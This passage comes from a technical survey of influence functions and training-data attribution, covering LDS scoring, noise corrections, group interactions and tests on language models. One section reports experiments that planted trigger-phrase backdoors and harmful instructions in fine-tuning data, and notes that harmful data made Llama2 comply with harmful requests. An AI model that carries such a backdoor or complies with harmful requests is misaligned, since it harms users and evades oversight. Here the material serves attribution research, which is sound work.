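(They add up the scores of the examples that each subset keeps, which is equivalent because the scores of all the examples have a fixed total.)

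They used 100 subsets, between 5 and 100 seeds per subset, and up to 2,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, with 20 seeds, this took 2,000 training runs, but the same networks can be reused for every query and every attribution method. Researchers have begun to share such runs. Vary and colleagues published the results of 12,000 runs of a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and 8,000 runs each of BERT and GPT-2. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) releases a software library that includes SOURCE and MAGIC, and EleutherAI's *GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2 with checkpoints and optimizer state* includes each query's LDS for SOURCE and for an influence function.

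Leaving out the 4 and a zero from the numbers 0, 0, 0, 4 lowers their mean by 1, while leaving out two zeros raises it by 1. The summed influence estimates for these changes are −0.5 and +0.5. The LDS measures only how well the estimates rank the subsets. The ranking here is perfect, so the LDS is 1 even though each estimate is half the true change.

### Current scores

On most networks, influence functions have an LDS well above zero but far below 1. In one of the better results, Vary and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText-2 and got an LDS of 0.464. They averaged influence scores over ten models and retrained on each subset with five seeds. If the predicted and measured losses are roughly normally distributed, an LDS of 0.464 means that the estimates correctly predict which of two random halves of the data gives the lower loss after training about 66 percent of the time, compared with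 50 percent for guessing.

On the same models, methods that use less information than influence functions tend to do worse, and methods that follow the training run tend to do better. On FashionMNIST, the influence function scored 0.30 from a single run, between TracIn's 0.20 and SOURCE's 0.46. When Bae and colleagues averaged scores over ten runs, SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10.

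MAGIC's much higher score on CIFAR-10 isn't directly comparable with these figures, because its predictions didn't have to hold for other seeds.

### How training noise lowers the score

Even with half the data removed, the results of retraining contain noise. Vary and colleagues calculate how much this lowers the LDS. For a given subset, let G be the predicted output and F the average output over all possible seeds. Averaging over R seeds measures F + e, where e is the remaining noise. The noise averages to zero for every subset and is independent of the predictions, so it leaves the covariance between subsets unchanged:

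Cov(G, F + e) = Cov(G, F).

But it does add variance. If F has variance σ_F² between subsets and a single run has noise of variance σ_run², then

Var(F + e) = σ_F² + σ_run²/R.

A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so

measured correlation = Cov(G, F) / (σ_G √(σ_F² + σ_run²/R)) = true correlation / √(1 + ν/R),

where ν = σ_run²/σ_F² is the noise-to-signal ratio. The table shows the share of the true correlation that remains, using the median ratio over queries for each network.

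| Network and data | Ratio ν | 1 seed | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 48% | 77% | 92% |
| BERT, QNLI | 0.19 | 92% | 98% | over 99% |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 85% | 96% | 99% |

(QNLI pairs questions with sentences that may contain the answer.)

So if the true correlation on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, a test with one seed per subset will give about 0.24, however many subsets it uses. BERT and GPT-2 have much less noise, probably because they start from pretrained parameters, whereas the ResNet-9 starts from a new random initialization in each run. The GPT-2 runs also used the same seeds for every subset, so any shift that a seed causes in all subsets doesn't affect the ranking, and the ratio of 0.39 excludes such shifts.

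Noise therefore explains very little of the shortfall on GPT-2, since correcting its LDS of 0.464 for the noise that remains with five seeds raises it only to about 0.48. The rest must have other causes, such as errors in the influence scores, remaining differences between the ten models' scores, or group effects that differ from the sum of the individual effects. Better damping might also have helped, since these scores used a damping of only 10⁻⁸.

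### Correcting for the noise

Training more networks per subset reduces the noise, but with a fixed number of runs it leaves fewer subsets. Vary and colleagues instead estimate the noise from the differences between networks trained on the same subset, which takes only two seeds per subset, and subtract its contribution to the variance. For example, if the signal variance is 1 and the noise variance is 3.43, averages over two seeds have a variance of 1 + 3.43/2 = 2.715. Correcting for the noise then raises a measured correlation of 0.30 to 0.30 × √2.715 = 0.49.

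According to their error bounds, halving the error takes eight times as many training runs with ordinary averaging, even with the best division between seeds and subsets, and four times as many with the correction. On CIFAR-10, the correction with two seeds removed much of the bias that remained after ordinary averaging over twenty seeds.

The formula applies to Pearson correlations, whereas the LDS is a Spearman correlation. Vary and colleagues convert between the two by assuming that predictions and outputs are jointly normal:

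Spearman = (6/π) arcsin(Pearson/2).

The results differed from what this assumption implies by less than 0.006 on average across 220 combinations of dataset, method and number of runs, although the GPT-2 data were visibly not normally distributed.

Using few subsets also biases the Spearman correlation, which tends to be too low when the results are positively correlated and normally distributed. If the true correlation is 0.46, estimates from four subsets would average about 0.38, but with 100 subsets the bias is less than 0.005. Averaging over thousands of queries doesn't remove the bias, because it has the same direction for most queries. After correction for this bias, an estimate of TRAK's LDS from four subsets of CIFAR-10 had an error of 3.2 percent relative to the result from 300 subsets.

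### The drop when only one example is missing

Bae and colleagues computed the LDS for subsets of different sizes and found that the ranking of the attribution methods was usually about the same. The sharp drop for single removals affected every method, including SOURCE. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) uses a similar range of subset sizes, keeping 10 to 70 percent of the data on average.

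According to the noise formula, the LDS should drop sharply for single removals even if the scores are equally good for single examples. If effects add up and an image matters equally in both settings, going from random halves to single removals on CIFAR-10 divides the signal variance by 12,500. This raises the ratio of noise variance to signal variance from 3.43 to about 43,000. With 20 independent seeds per removal, even perfect scores would have a correlation of only 0.02 with the measured effects. A low LDS for single removals is therefore very weak evidence against the scores.

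### Noise in the influence scores

Influence scores also vary with the network used to compute them. The same derivation applies to this noise. If its variance is c times that of the stable part of the predictions, averaging over E networks gives

measured correlation ≈ true correlation / √((1 + ν/R)(1 + c/E)).

At the earlier estimate of c = 1.6 for influence functions on FashionMNIST, scores from one network reach 62 percent of the correlation that an average over unlimited networks would have. Averaging over two networks raises this to 75 percent, and averaging over ten raises it to 93 percent. Vary and colleagues used scores from two networks to forecast the LDS for averages over more networks. The forecasts were within 0.008 of the measured values on all three datasets, though TRAK needed five networks on CIFAR-10 because its scores varied more.

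Removing training noise gives a better measurement of the scores the analyst already has, while removing noise from the scores shows the accuracy the analyst could reach by training more networks. An analyst with one deployed model and no budget to train others has to use the noisy scores, so the LDS of a ten-model average overstates how accurate their scores would be.

### Two duplicate examples

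The LDS test adds up the scores of individual examples, but the effects of removing examples often don't add up. Suppose a model has one parameter θ and is trained on two identical examples with label 1, each with a loss of ½(θ − 1)². Training minimizes the total loss plus a small penalty of 0.05θ². With c copies of the example in the training set, the optimum is θ = c/(c + 0.1). Removing one copy lowers θ from about 0.95 to 0.91, but removing both lowers it to 0.

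| Removed from the training set | θ after retraining | True change | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| One copy | 0.91 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| Both copies | 0 | −0.95 | −0.05 |

Removing one of two copies hardly matters because the model still learns the same thing from the other. Removing both eliminates what the model learned from them, and the summed influence estimate misses 95 percent of that effect. Part of the error comes from adding up individual effects, since even the exact leave-one-out effects would sum to only −0.09.

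The error has the opposite direction when one adds data. If a model starts with neither copy, adding one raises θ by 0.91. Two such effects sum to 1.82, but adding both copies raises θ by only 0.95.

Real datasets contain many near-duplicates. *GRASP* (2026) treats summed influence scores as brittle for text with duplicates and clusters of similar documents, so it adds a term for interactions between training examples. Tests on random subsets rarely reveal the full problem, because a random half of the data almost never leaves out an entire large cluster.

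### Estimating the interactions

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, tested groups in which interactions between examples matter. They built each group by choosing a training example at random and adding the examples for which the model made the most similar predictions. Most groups had 400 examples. For each of six combinations of model and dataset, they retrained without each of 50 groups in turn and measured the change in average test loss. Summed influence scores ranked the groups well for some models on MNIST, but their correlation with the measured changes was close to zero in the harder settings.

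Their estimator keeps the usual estimate of the parameter change but no longer treats the test loss as a straight line. Let u be the sum of H⁻¹∇L(z, θ\*) over the removed examples, f the test loss, and H_f the Hessian of f. The estimated change in f is

(1/n) ∇fᵀu + (1/(2n²)) uᵀH_f u.

The first term is the usual sum of influence scores. The second contains a product for every pair of removed examples, which is positive if the two examples move the parameters in directions that affect the test loss similarly. For logistic regression, Heo and colleagues show that similar examples tend to be redundant if they have the same label and complementary if they have different labels. Adding the second term gave the highest correlation in all six settings, with increases of up to 0.67.

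But the interaction term can't correct a bad estimate of the parameter change. In the example with two copies, removing both raises the loss on an identical query from 0.001 to 0.5. The ordinary estimate of this rise is 0.002, and the interaction term increases it only to 0.003. An earlier method refines the estimate of the parameter change, the source of the error here, but it was unstable in tests by Heo and colleagues.

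Interactions also matter for choosing training data. Heo and colleagues selected 5 percent of about 270,000 instruction examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on each of seven tasks. Choosing the examples with the highest individual influence gave an average score of 57.3, worse than the 63.0 from random selection. Penalizing overlap between the chosen examples raised the average to 66.9. The two influence methods differed only in this penalty, so the poor result of the first doesn't show that its individual scores were useless. In a smaller test on MNIST, the examples with the highest scores came from only a few classes, so a classifier trained on them had too few examples of the others.

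### The PBRF for a group

The proximal Bregman response function also has a version for groups. Choi and colleagues replace the single loss with a sum over the group S:

D(θ) − ε Σ_{z∈S} L(z, θ) + ½λ‖θ − θˢ‖².

The two penalties stay the same, and the sum of the damped Gauss-Newton influence scores gives the first-order change in this objective's minimum.

They also propose a correction that subtracts the curvature contributed by the removed examples, much like the leverage correction for a single example. In the example with two copies, the total curvature is 2.1, and the copies contribute 2 of it. The ordinary estimate divides their combined gradient of −0.095 by 2.1. The correction divides it by the remaining 0.1, which gives the true change of −0.95.

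For neural networks, Choi and colleagues split the group into two clusters and chose a separate weight for each cluster's contribution. This helps when parts of a group have opposing effects, which can cancel out in a plain sum. They compared the predicted changes in query loss with those given by the PBRF over 100 random groups per model. They measured agreement with R², which is 1 only if the predictions match in size as well as order.

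| Model and share of data removed | Summed influence, R² | With two weighted clusters, R² |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, dogs and fish, 30% | 0.891 | 0.945 |
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10, 1% | 0.965 | 0.975 |

The plain sum was close to the PBRF in both cases. This suggests that adding up scores is not a major source of error for random groups of these sizes when the PBRF is the target. The far lower correlations with retraining would then come mainly from the differences between retraining and the PBRF. This comparison is indirect because LDS tests usually remove half the data, and linear estimates become less accurate as more data is removed.

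Summing scores can be a major source of error in predicting the results of retraining. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) fitted nonlinear models to the results of retraining on different combinations of training groups. One model's direct predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.738 with new retraining results. Reducing each group to a single score and adding up the scores lowered the correlation to 0.386. A method can therefore have a low LDS even if it captures a good deal about how the data affect the network, because the LDS uses only one number per example or group.

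### What a good LDS says about single examples

Adding up hundreds of scores over a random subset doesn't inflate the LDS by cancelling errors in the individual scores, because it multiplies the variance of the errors and of the true effects by the same factor. If effects are additive and there is no training noise, the Pearson correlation between predicted and measured totals therefore equals the correlation between the individual scores and the individual effects.

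A method can achieve a high correlation over the whole dataset without being able to tell similar examples apart. Suppose a dataset has ten classes of 5,000 images each, and the average effect of removing an image is 1 for images in the query's class and −1/9 for the others. Within each class, the effects have a standard deviation of 0.15. A method that gives every image its class average would have a correlation of 0.91 with the true effects, and so an LDS of about 0.9. But it could not rank the images within the query's class, and an analyst who looks at the ten most influential images relies on that ranking.

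The duplicates raise a different problem, because an example's effect in random halves of the data can differ from its effect in the full dataset. Adding one copy to a random half raises θ by 0.91 if the other copy is missing and by 0.04 if it is present. Each happens about half the time, so the average effect is about 0.48. This average is the best single score for an LDS test, but it is eleven times the leave-one-out effect in the full dataset. An unrelated example that changes θ by 0.2 in every subset would rank below the copies by average effect and above them by leave-one-out effect. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) points out that changing the question can change the ranking even if every effect is computed exactly.

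Some direct evidence suggests that scores can work about equally well for groups and single examples. In Li and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, LoRIF's LDS for random halves was 0.34, close to its correlation of 0.40 with the averaged effects of removing single examples. The two tests used training sets of different sizes, so the higher correlation doesn't show that the scores are more accurate for single examples. But the similar results make it unlikely that the LDS reflects only coarse properties such as an example's topic.

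Removing the examples with the highest scores tests the top of the ranking more directly. For each of 100 correctly classified test images, Bae and colleagues removed the training images that an attribution method rated most helpful, retrained with three seeds, and checked whether the network now misclassified the test image. SOURCE did better than every other method in this test on CIFAR-10, even though it did not have the highest LDS on that dataset. So the method that best predicts the effects of removing random subsets is not always the best at finding the few examples a prediction depends on.

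## Checking influence scores in language models

Retraining tests are practical for small models but not for the pretraining of large language models. The leave-one-out test by Li and colleagues took 2,550 training runs to measure 50 removals from a set of 1,024 sequences. A pretraining set of 5.6 billion tokens may contain 146 million sentences. If each sentence's effect shrinks in proportion to the size of the training set and training noise stays the same, detecting that effect takes about 20 billion times as many runs, and each run takes far longer.

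One substitute for retraining is to compare an influence estimate with one that takes more compute. Heo and colleagues tested their compressed gradients against retraining on GPT-2, but for models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, they checked only whether compressed and uncompressed gradients gave the same rankings. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* used the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) as its reference. Such comparisons can reveal errors from compression or the solver, but not errors that the reference also has.

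Another substitute is the "tail patch", which trains the finished model a little more on an example and measures how the query's probability changes. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) found that tail patches agreed with retraining without the top-scoring examples, but it checked only five queries. The tail patch also favors influence functions, because it starts from the trained parameters.

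Researchers can also build a training set in which they know which examples should teach the model a particular thing, and check whether those examples get high scores. The difficulty is deciding which examples should score highly.

### Resemblance, content and effect

People take a high influence score to mean that the training example resembles the query, that it contains what the model learned, or that removing it would change the output. One of these can be true without the others. For the query "The capital of the Czech Republic is Prague", a training example could resemble the query even though removing it would not change the output.

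| Training sentence | Resembles the query? | States the fact? | Would removal change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Portugal is Lisbon." | Yes | No | Probably not |
| "Czech ministers met in Prague, their capital." | Partly | Yes | Hardly, if many other sentences state it |
| "Warsaw lies on the Vistula." | No | No | Possibly, along with other sentences about Warsaw |

The last row is based on a real case. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences about Warsaw and many other places from a training set, the new model correctly chose Prague where the original model had been wrong. They think Warsaw had been competing with Prague as an answer.

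The influence formula is meant to estimate the effect of removing a training example, but most tests on language models check the content of examples instead, which is easier to verify.

### Training with and without a property

Sindlinger and colleagues pretrained one GPT-2-type model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that contained a chosen property. They kept only the queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, and checked whether influence scores identified the removed sentences.

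They studied four grammatical phenomena, with training sets of 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens:

- Reflexives: "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself".
- Negative polarity items, words such as "anymore" that usually need a negation: "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore".
- Quantifiers after "there": "There are few cars", not "There are all cars".
- Wh-islands, which restrict how questions can split a phrase: "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?"

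Each query was a pair of sentences like these. The researchers ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one, which should cancel whatever the two have in common. They compared K-FAC with GradSim, which uses the cosine similarity between gradients without using curvature, and TrackStar, which estimates curvature from the gradients of training examples and queries. The table gives results for the largest models. The last three columns show the percentage of the ten highest-scoring sentences that contained the phenomenon.

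| Phenomenon | Accuracy, full / filtered | Queries kept | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1 / 91.3 | 69 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0 / 54.0 | 33 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Wh-islands | 58.7 / 44.5 | 191 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Reflexives | 75.0 / 49.9 | 354 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

K-FAC did best on all four phenomena, which fits earlier evidence that better curvature estimates help. Training set size mattered little except for reflexives, where recovery was much higher in models trained on less data.

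TrackStar was the best method for facts, such as which city is a country's capital. It reached 35 percent for a model trained on Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and 26 percent for one trained on Wikipedia. These rates are far above chance, since the sentences removed for all the facts together made up only 1.2 percent of the Wikipedia corpus.

The results for facts are hard to interpret, however, because accuracy on Wikipedia facts that the corpus supported fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 percent after filtering. The full model got 261 facts right that the filtered model missed, but the filtered model also got 158 right that the full model missed. The two models were trained on their data in different orders, and with only one seed. If random variation flips answers equally often in both directions, up to 60 percent of the 261 facts may have entered the test by chance. Influence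 functions would be unlikely to trace those answers to the removed sentences.

An analyst would also usually get worse results than those in the table, because they rarely have a matching incorrect sentence to subtract. Ranking by the correct sentence alone worked about as well for facts, wh-islands and quantifiers, but much worse for reflexives and negative polarity items.

### High scorers without the property

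Most of the remaining high scorers in the grammar tests were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun but could help a model learn to match "himself" to "boy". In the tests of facts on Wikipedia, 19 percent of the sentences in K-FAC's top-ten lists mentioned both entities in the fact, such as Paris and France, and 66 percent mentioned only one.

Some high scores came from the way the researchers calculated them. They compressed the gradients and scaled them to equal length, so that a few examples with very large gradients would not dominate every ranking. This can change which example ranks first. Suppose one training example's gradient, after the curvature correction, has length 10 and a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the query's, while another's has length 1 and a similarity of 0.9. For a query gradient of length 1, the first example ranks higher without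 scaling (3 versus 0.9), but the second ranks higher with it (0.9 versus 0.3). Scaling also favors very short texts, where a single name makes up most of the gradient. About 22 percent of the top sentences for Wikipedia facts were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

Compressing the training gradients also changed the rankings. On 16 query pairs per phenomenon, scores computed without compression had Spearman correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with the compressed scores. Yet the share of top-ten sentences with the phenomenon was at most 6 percentage points below that of the best method. Two methods can therefore do about equally well on this test while ranking individual sentences quite differently.

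Sindlinger and colleagues removed all the sentences with a given property, whatever their influence scores, so their experiment can't show whether high-scoring sentences without the property mattered. Dai, Zhou and colleagues tested this directly in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026). They trained five models of 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that did not contain the phenomenon and retrained with the same initialization and data order.

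Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy on new test pairs more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for every phenomenon and every model. The median extra drop was about 12 percentage points. In the five phenomena where the comparison was possible, it also lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences that contained the phenomenon. Removing the influential sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on the others by a median of only 0.3 points.

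A sentence without the property is therefore not necessarily a scoring error, and the recovery rates above may understate how useful the scores are. But Dai and colleagues removed 2.5 percent of the corpus at a time, so their results don't show that the order within the 60,000 is right. The drops were also largest for phenomena that the models had barely learned. The new test pairs came from the same sentence templates as the pairs used for scoring, so the drops may partly reflect worse handling of those templates instead of worse grammar.

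### Comparison with word matching

If influence scores mostly reflected how closely a document resembles the query, a word search could produce similar scores with much less computation. The usual baseline is BM25, which doesn't use the model and scores a document by the query words it contains, giving rare words more weight.

In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) ranked 100,000 documents by influence and by similarity for 100 queries. For OLMo2-1B, the two top-100 lists shared 11 percent of their documents on average, compared with 0.1 percent expected by chance. When the influence scores left out curvature, the overlap was only 1 percent. Influence scores thus favor documents that share words with the query, although the two lists mostly differ. The researchers did not retrain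 the models, so the comparison can't show which list is better.

In the tests by Sindlinger and colleagues, BM25 recovered reflexives perfectly, matched the best influence method on wh-islands, and did worse on the rest. It was bound to find the reflexives, because the researchers had identified those sentences by looking for words such as "himself", and the same words distinguish the two sentences in a query pair. For negative polarity items, the sentences in a pair often differ in the negation instead, so subtracting one BM25 score from the other cancels the contribution of the polarity item.

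Repeated words similarly helped the influence methods. Among the sentences that K-FAC correctly retrieved for the largest model, 79 to 99 percent used the same item as the query, depending on the phenomenon. A query with "himself" mostly retrieved sentences with "himself", so correct retrieval is only weak evidence that the scores reflect grammar rather than vocabulary.

BM25 did poorly on facts for a similar reason. Subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" cancels the contribution of "Paris", so any sentence about France ranks highly. BM25 improved substantially when the researchers used only the correct sentence.

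Dai and colleagues provide better evidence that influence scores measure more than word overlap. Removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing the influential ones. These results favor influence functions for predicting what a model would lose without certain data, though a word search may still be better for finding documents that state a given fact.

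### A negative result on fine-tuned models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded that influence functions mostly do not work on these models. They fine-tuned Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, on datasets with known categories of examples. Some datasets mixed harmful instructions with harmless ones, some contained several kinds of task, and some contained harmful requests with trigger phrases that unlocked a response. An attribution method succeeded if its top-scoring example belonged to the same category as the query.

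They compared LiSSA, a faster approximation called DataInf, and a dot product of gradients with RepSim, which compares the model's internal representations of two texts. These are the success rates for Llama2-7b, in percent:

| Task | Dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 20 of 40 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| Harmful examples, 20 of 250 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
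| Emotions, five classes | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Sentence transformations, ten classes | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
| Arithmetic, ten classes | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
| Poisoned examples, one trigger | 72.0 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 100 |
| Poisoned examples, five triggers | 42.6 | 42.6 | 26.0 | 100 |

With 20 harmful examples among 250, random guessing would succeed 8 percent of the time. Rates of 0.1 and 0.3 percent mean that the scores consistently favored harmless examples, possibly because a few of these had large gradients and topped almost every list. Scaling gradients to equal length is meant to prevent this problem.

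Li and colleagues assumed that the most influential examples should belong to the query's category. They fine-tuned models on the examples each method selected, but did not remove high-scoring examples and retrain. RepSim's selections gave better models on two of three datasets. This is some evidence about the usefulness of the selected examples, but redundancy among them could also explain the result.

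They propose three causes. The first is that the damped inverse of a large, low-rank Hessian is close to 1/λ times the identity matrix, so the curvature correction has almost no effect. Low rank alone doesn't imply this, because the gradients may lie largely in the few high-curvature directions, where the damped inverse scales them by far less than 1/λ. But LiSSA's results were nearly identical to those of the dot product, so the correction evidently did little in these experiments. The experiments are therefore weak evidence against influence functions with well-estimated curvature.

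The second proposed cause is uncertain convergence. The accuracy of the influence methods fluctuated between checkpoints, while RepSim's stayed high.

Their third explanation is that changes in parameters don't reflect changes in behavior. Fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data moved Llama2's parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data made the model comply with most harmful requests, so distance is a poor measure of behavior. But an influence score also depends on the direction of the change, because it is calculated by multiplying the estimated parameter change by the query's gradient, so two changes of the same size can have completely different scores.

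*First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) notes the mixed results on language models and suggests that a better choice of layers could make influence scores more accurate. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues challenge those results more directly. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents could have taught the model each one. RepSim, which had been nearly perfect for Li and colleagues, did poorly throughout. RepSim measures resemblance, which probably explains the difference. Harmful requests resemble one another, as do arithmetic problems, so resemblance can identify the right examples in those cases. Documents about different invented functions are alike except for the names and values, so resemblance is a poor way to tell which ones taught the model a particular fact.

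### Old and new causes of failure

Gradient-based methods also performed poorly on the invented facts. With one document per fact, EK-FAC recovered 70 percent of the correct documents, but with 50 documents per fact it recovered only 45 percent. TRAK fell from about 90 percent to below 10 percent. Adding documents that were worded like the query but described irrelevant functions reduced TRAK to zero, while BM25 still performed well because every function had a distinctive name.

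Yu and colleagues trace much of this to a problem already familiar from image classifiers, where a memorized image has almost no gradient. In a language model the same thing happens to individual tokens. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, the gradient of the usual loss, −log p, is −∇p/p. The gradient of the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)], is −∇p/[p(1 − p)]. So

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds.

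When the model assigns probability p = 0.999 to the token that states the fact, that token contributes a thousandth of what it would under the negative log-odds. Li and colleagues' results show that influence scores in language models also depend on damping and on the checkpoint, as they do in image classifiers.

Other failures are specific to text. A document's gradient combines the gradients of all its tokens, most of which are unrelated to the query. Suppose two tokens in a 200-token document each contribute 5 to the score, and the others contribute independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The two useful tokens add 10, which is less than the total noise's standard deviation of about 14. An image classifier has one label per image, so this dilution doesn't arise in the same way. Short fragments get high scores because of the opposite problem, in which a single name dominates the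 gradient.

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies, replacing the usual loss with the negative log-odds and averaging only the ten highest token scores in each document. They tested these on a dot product of gradients, using 50 documents per fact and imitation documents. The original method recovered 1 percent of the correct documents, compared with 35 percent with the new loss, 30 percent with the top ten tokens, and 100 percent with both.

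They also removed the highest-ranked documents in an existing fact-tracing benchmark and retrained with eight seeds. At the largest number of removals, accuracy fell by 46 percent with EK-FAC and both remedies, compared with 30 percent for ordinary EK-FAC. For TRAK, the new loss alone increased the drop from 8 to 40 percent. The new scores therefore identify documents that matter more for the model's answers, although they are no longer strictly influence functions.
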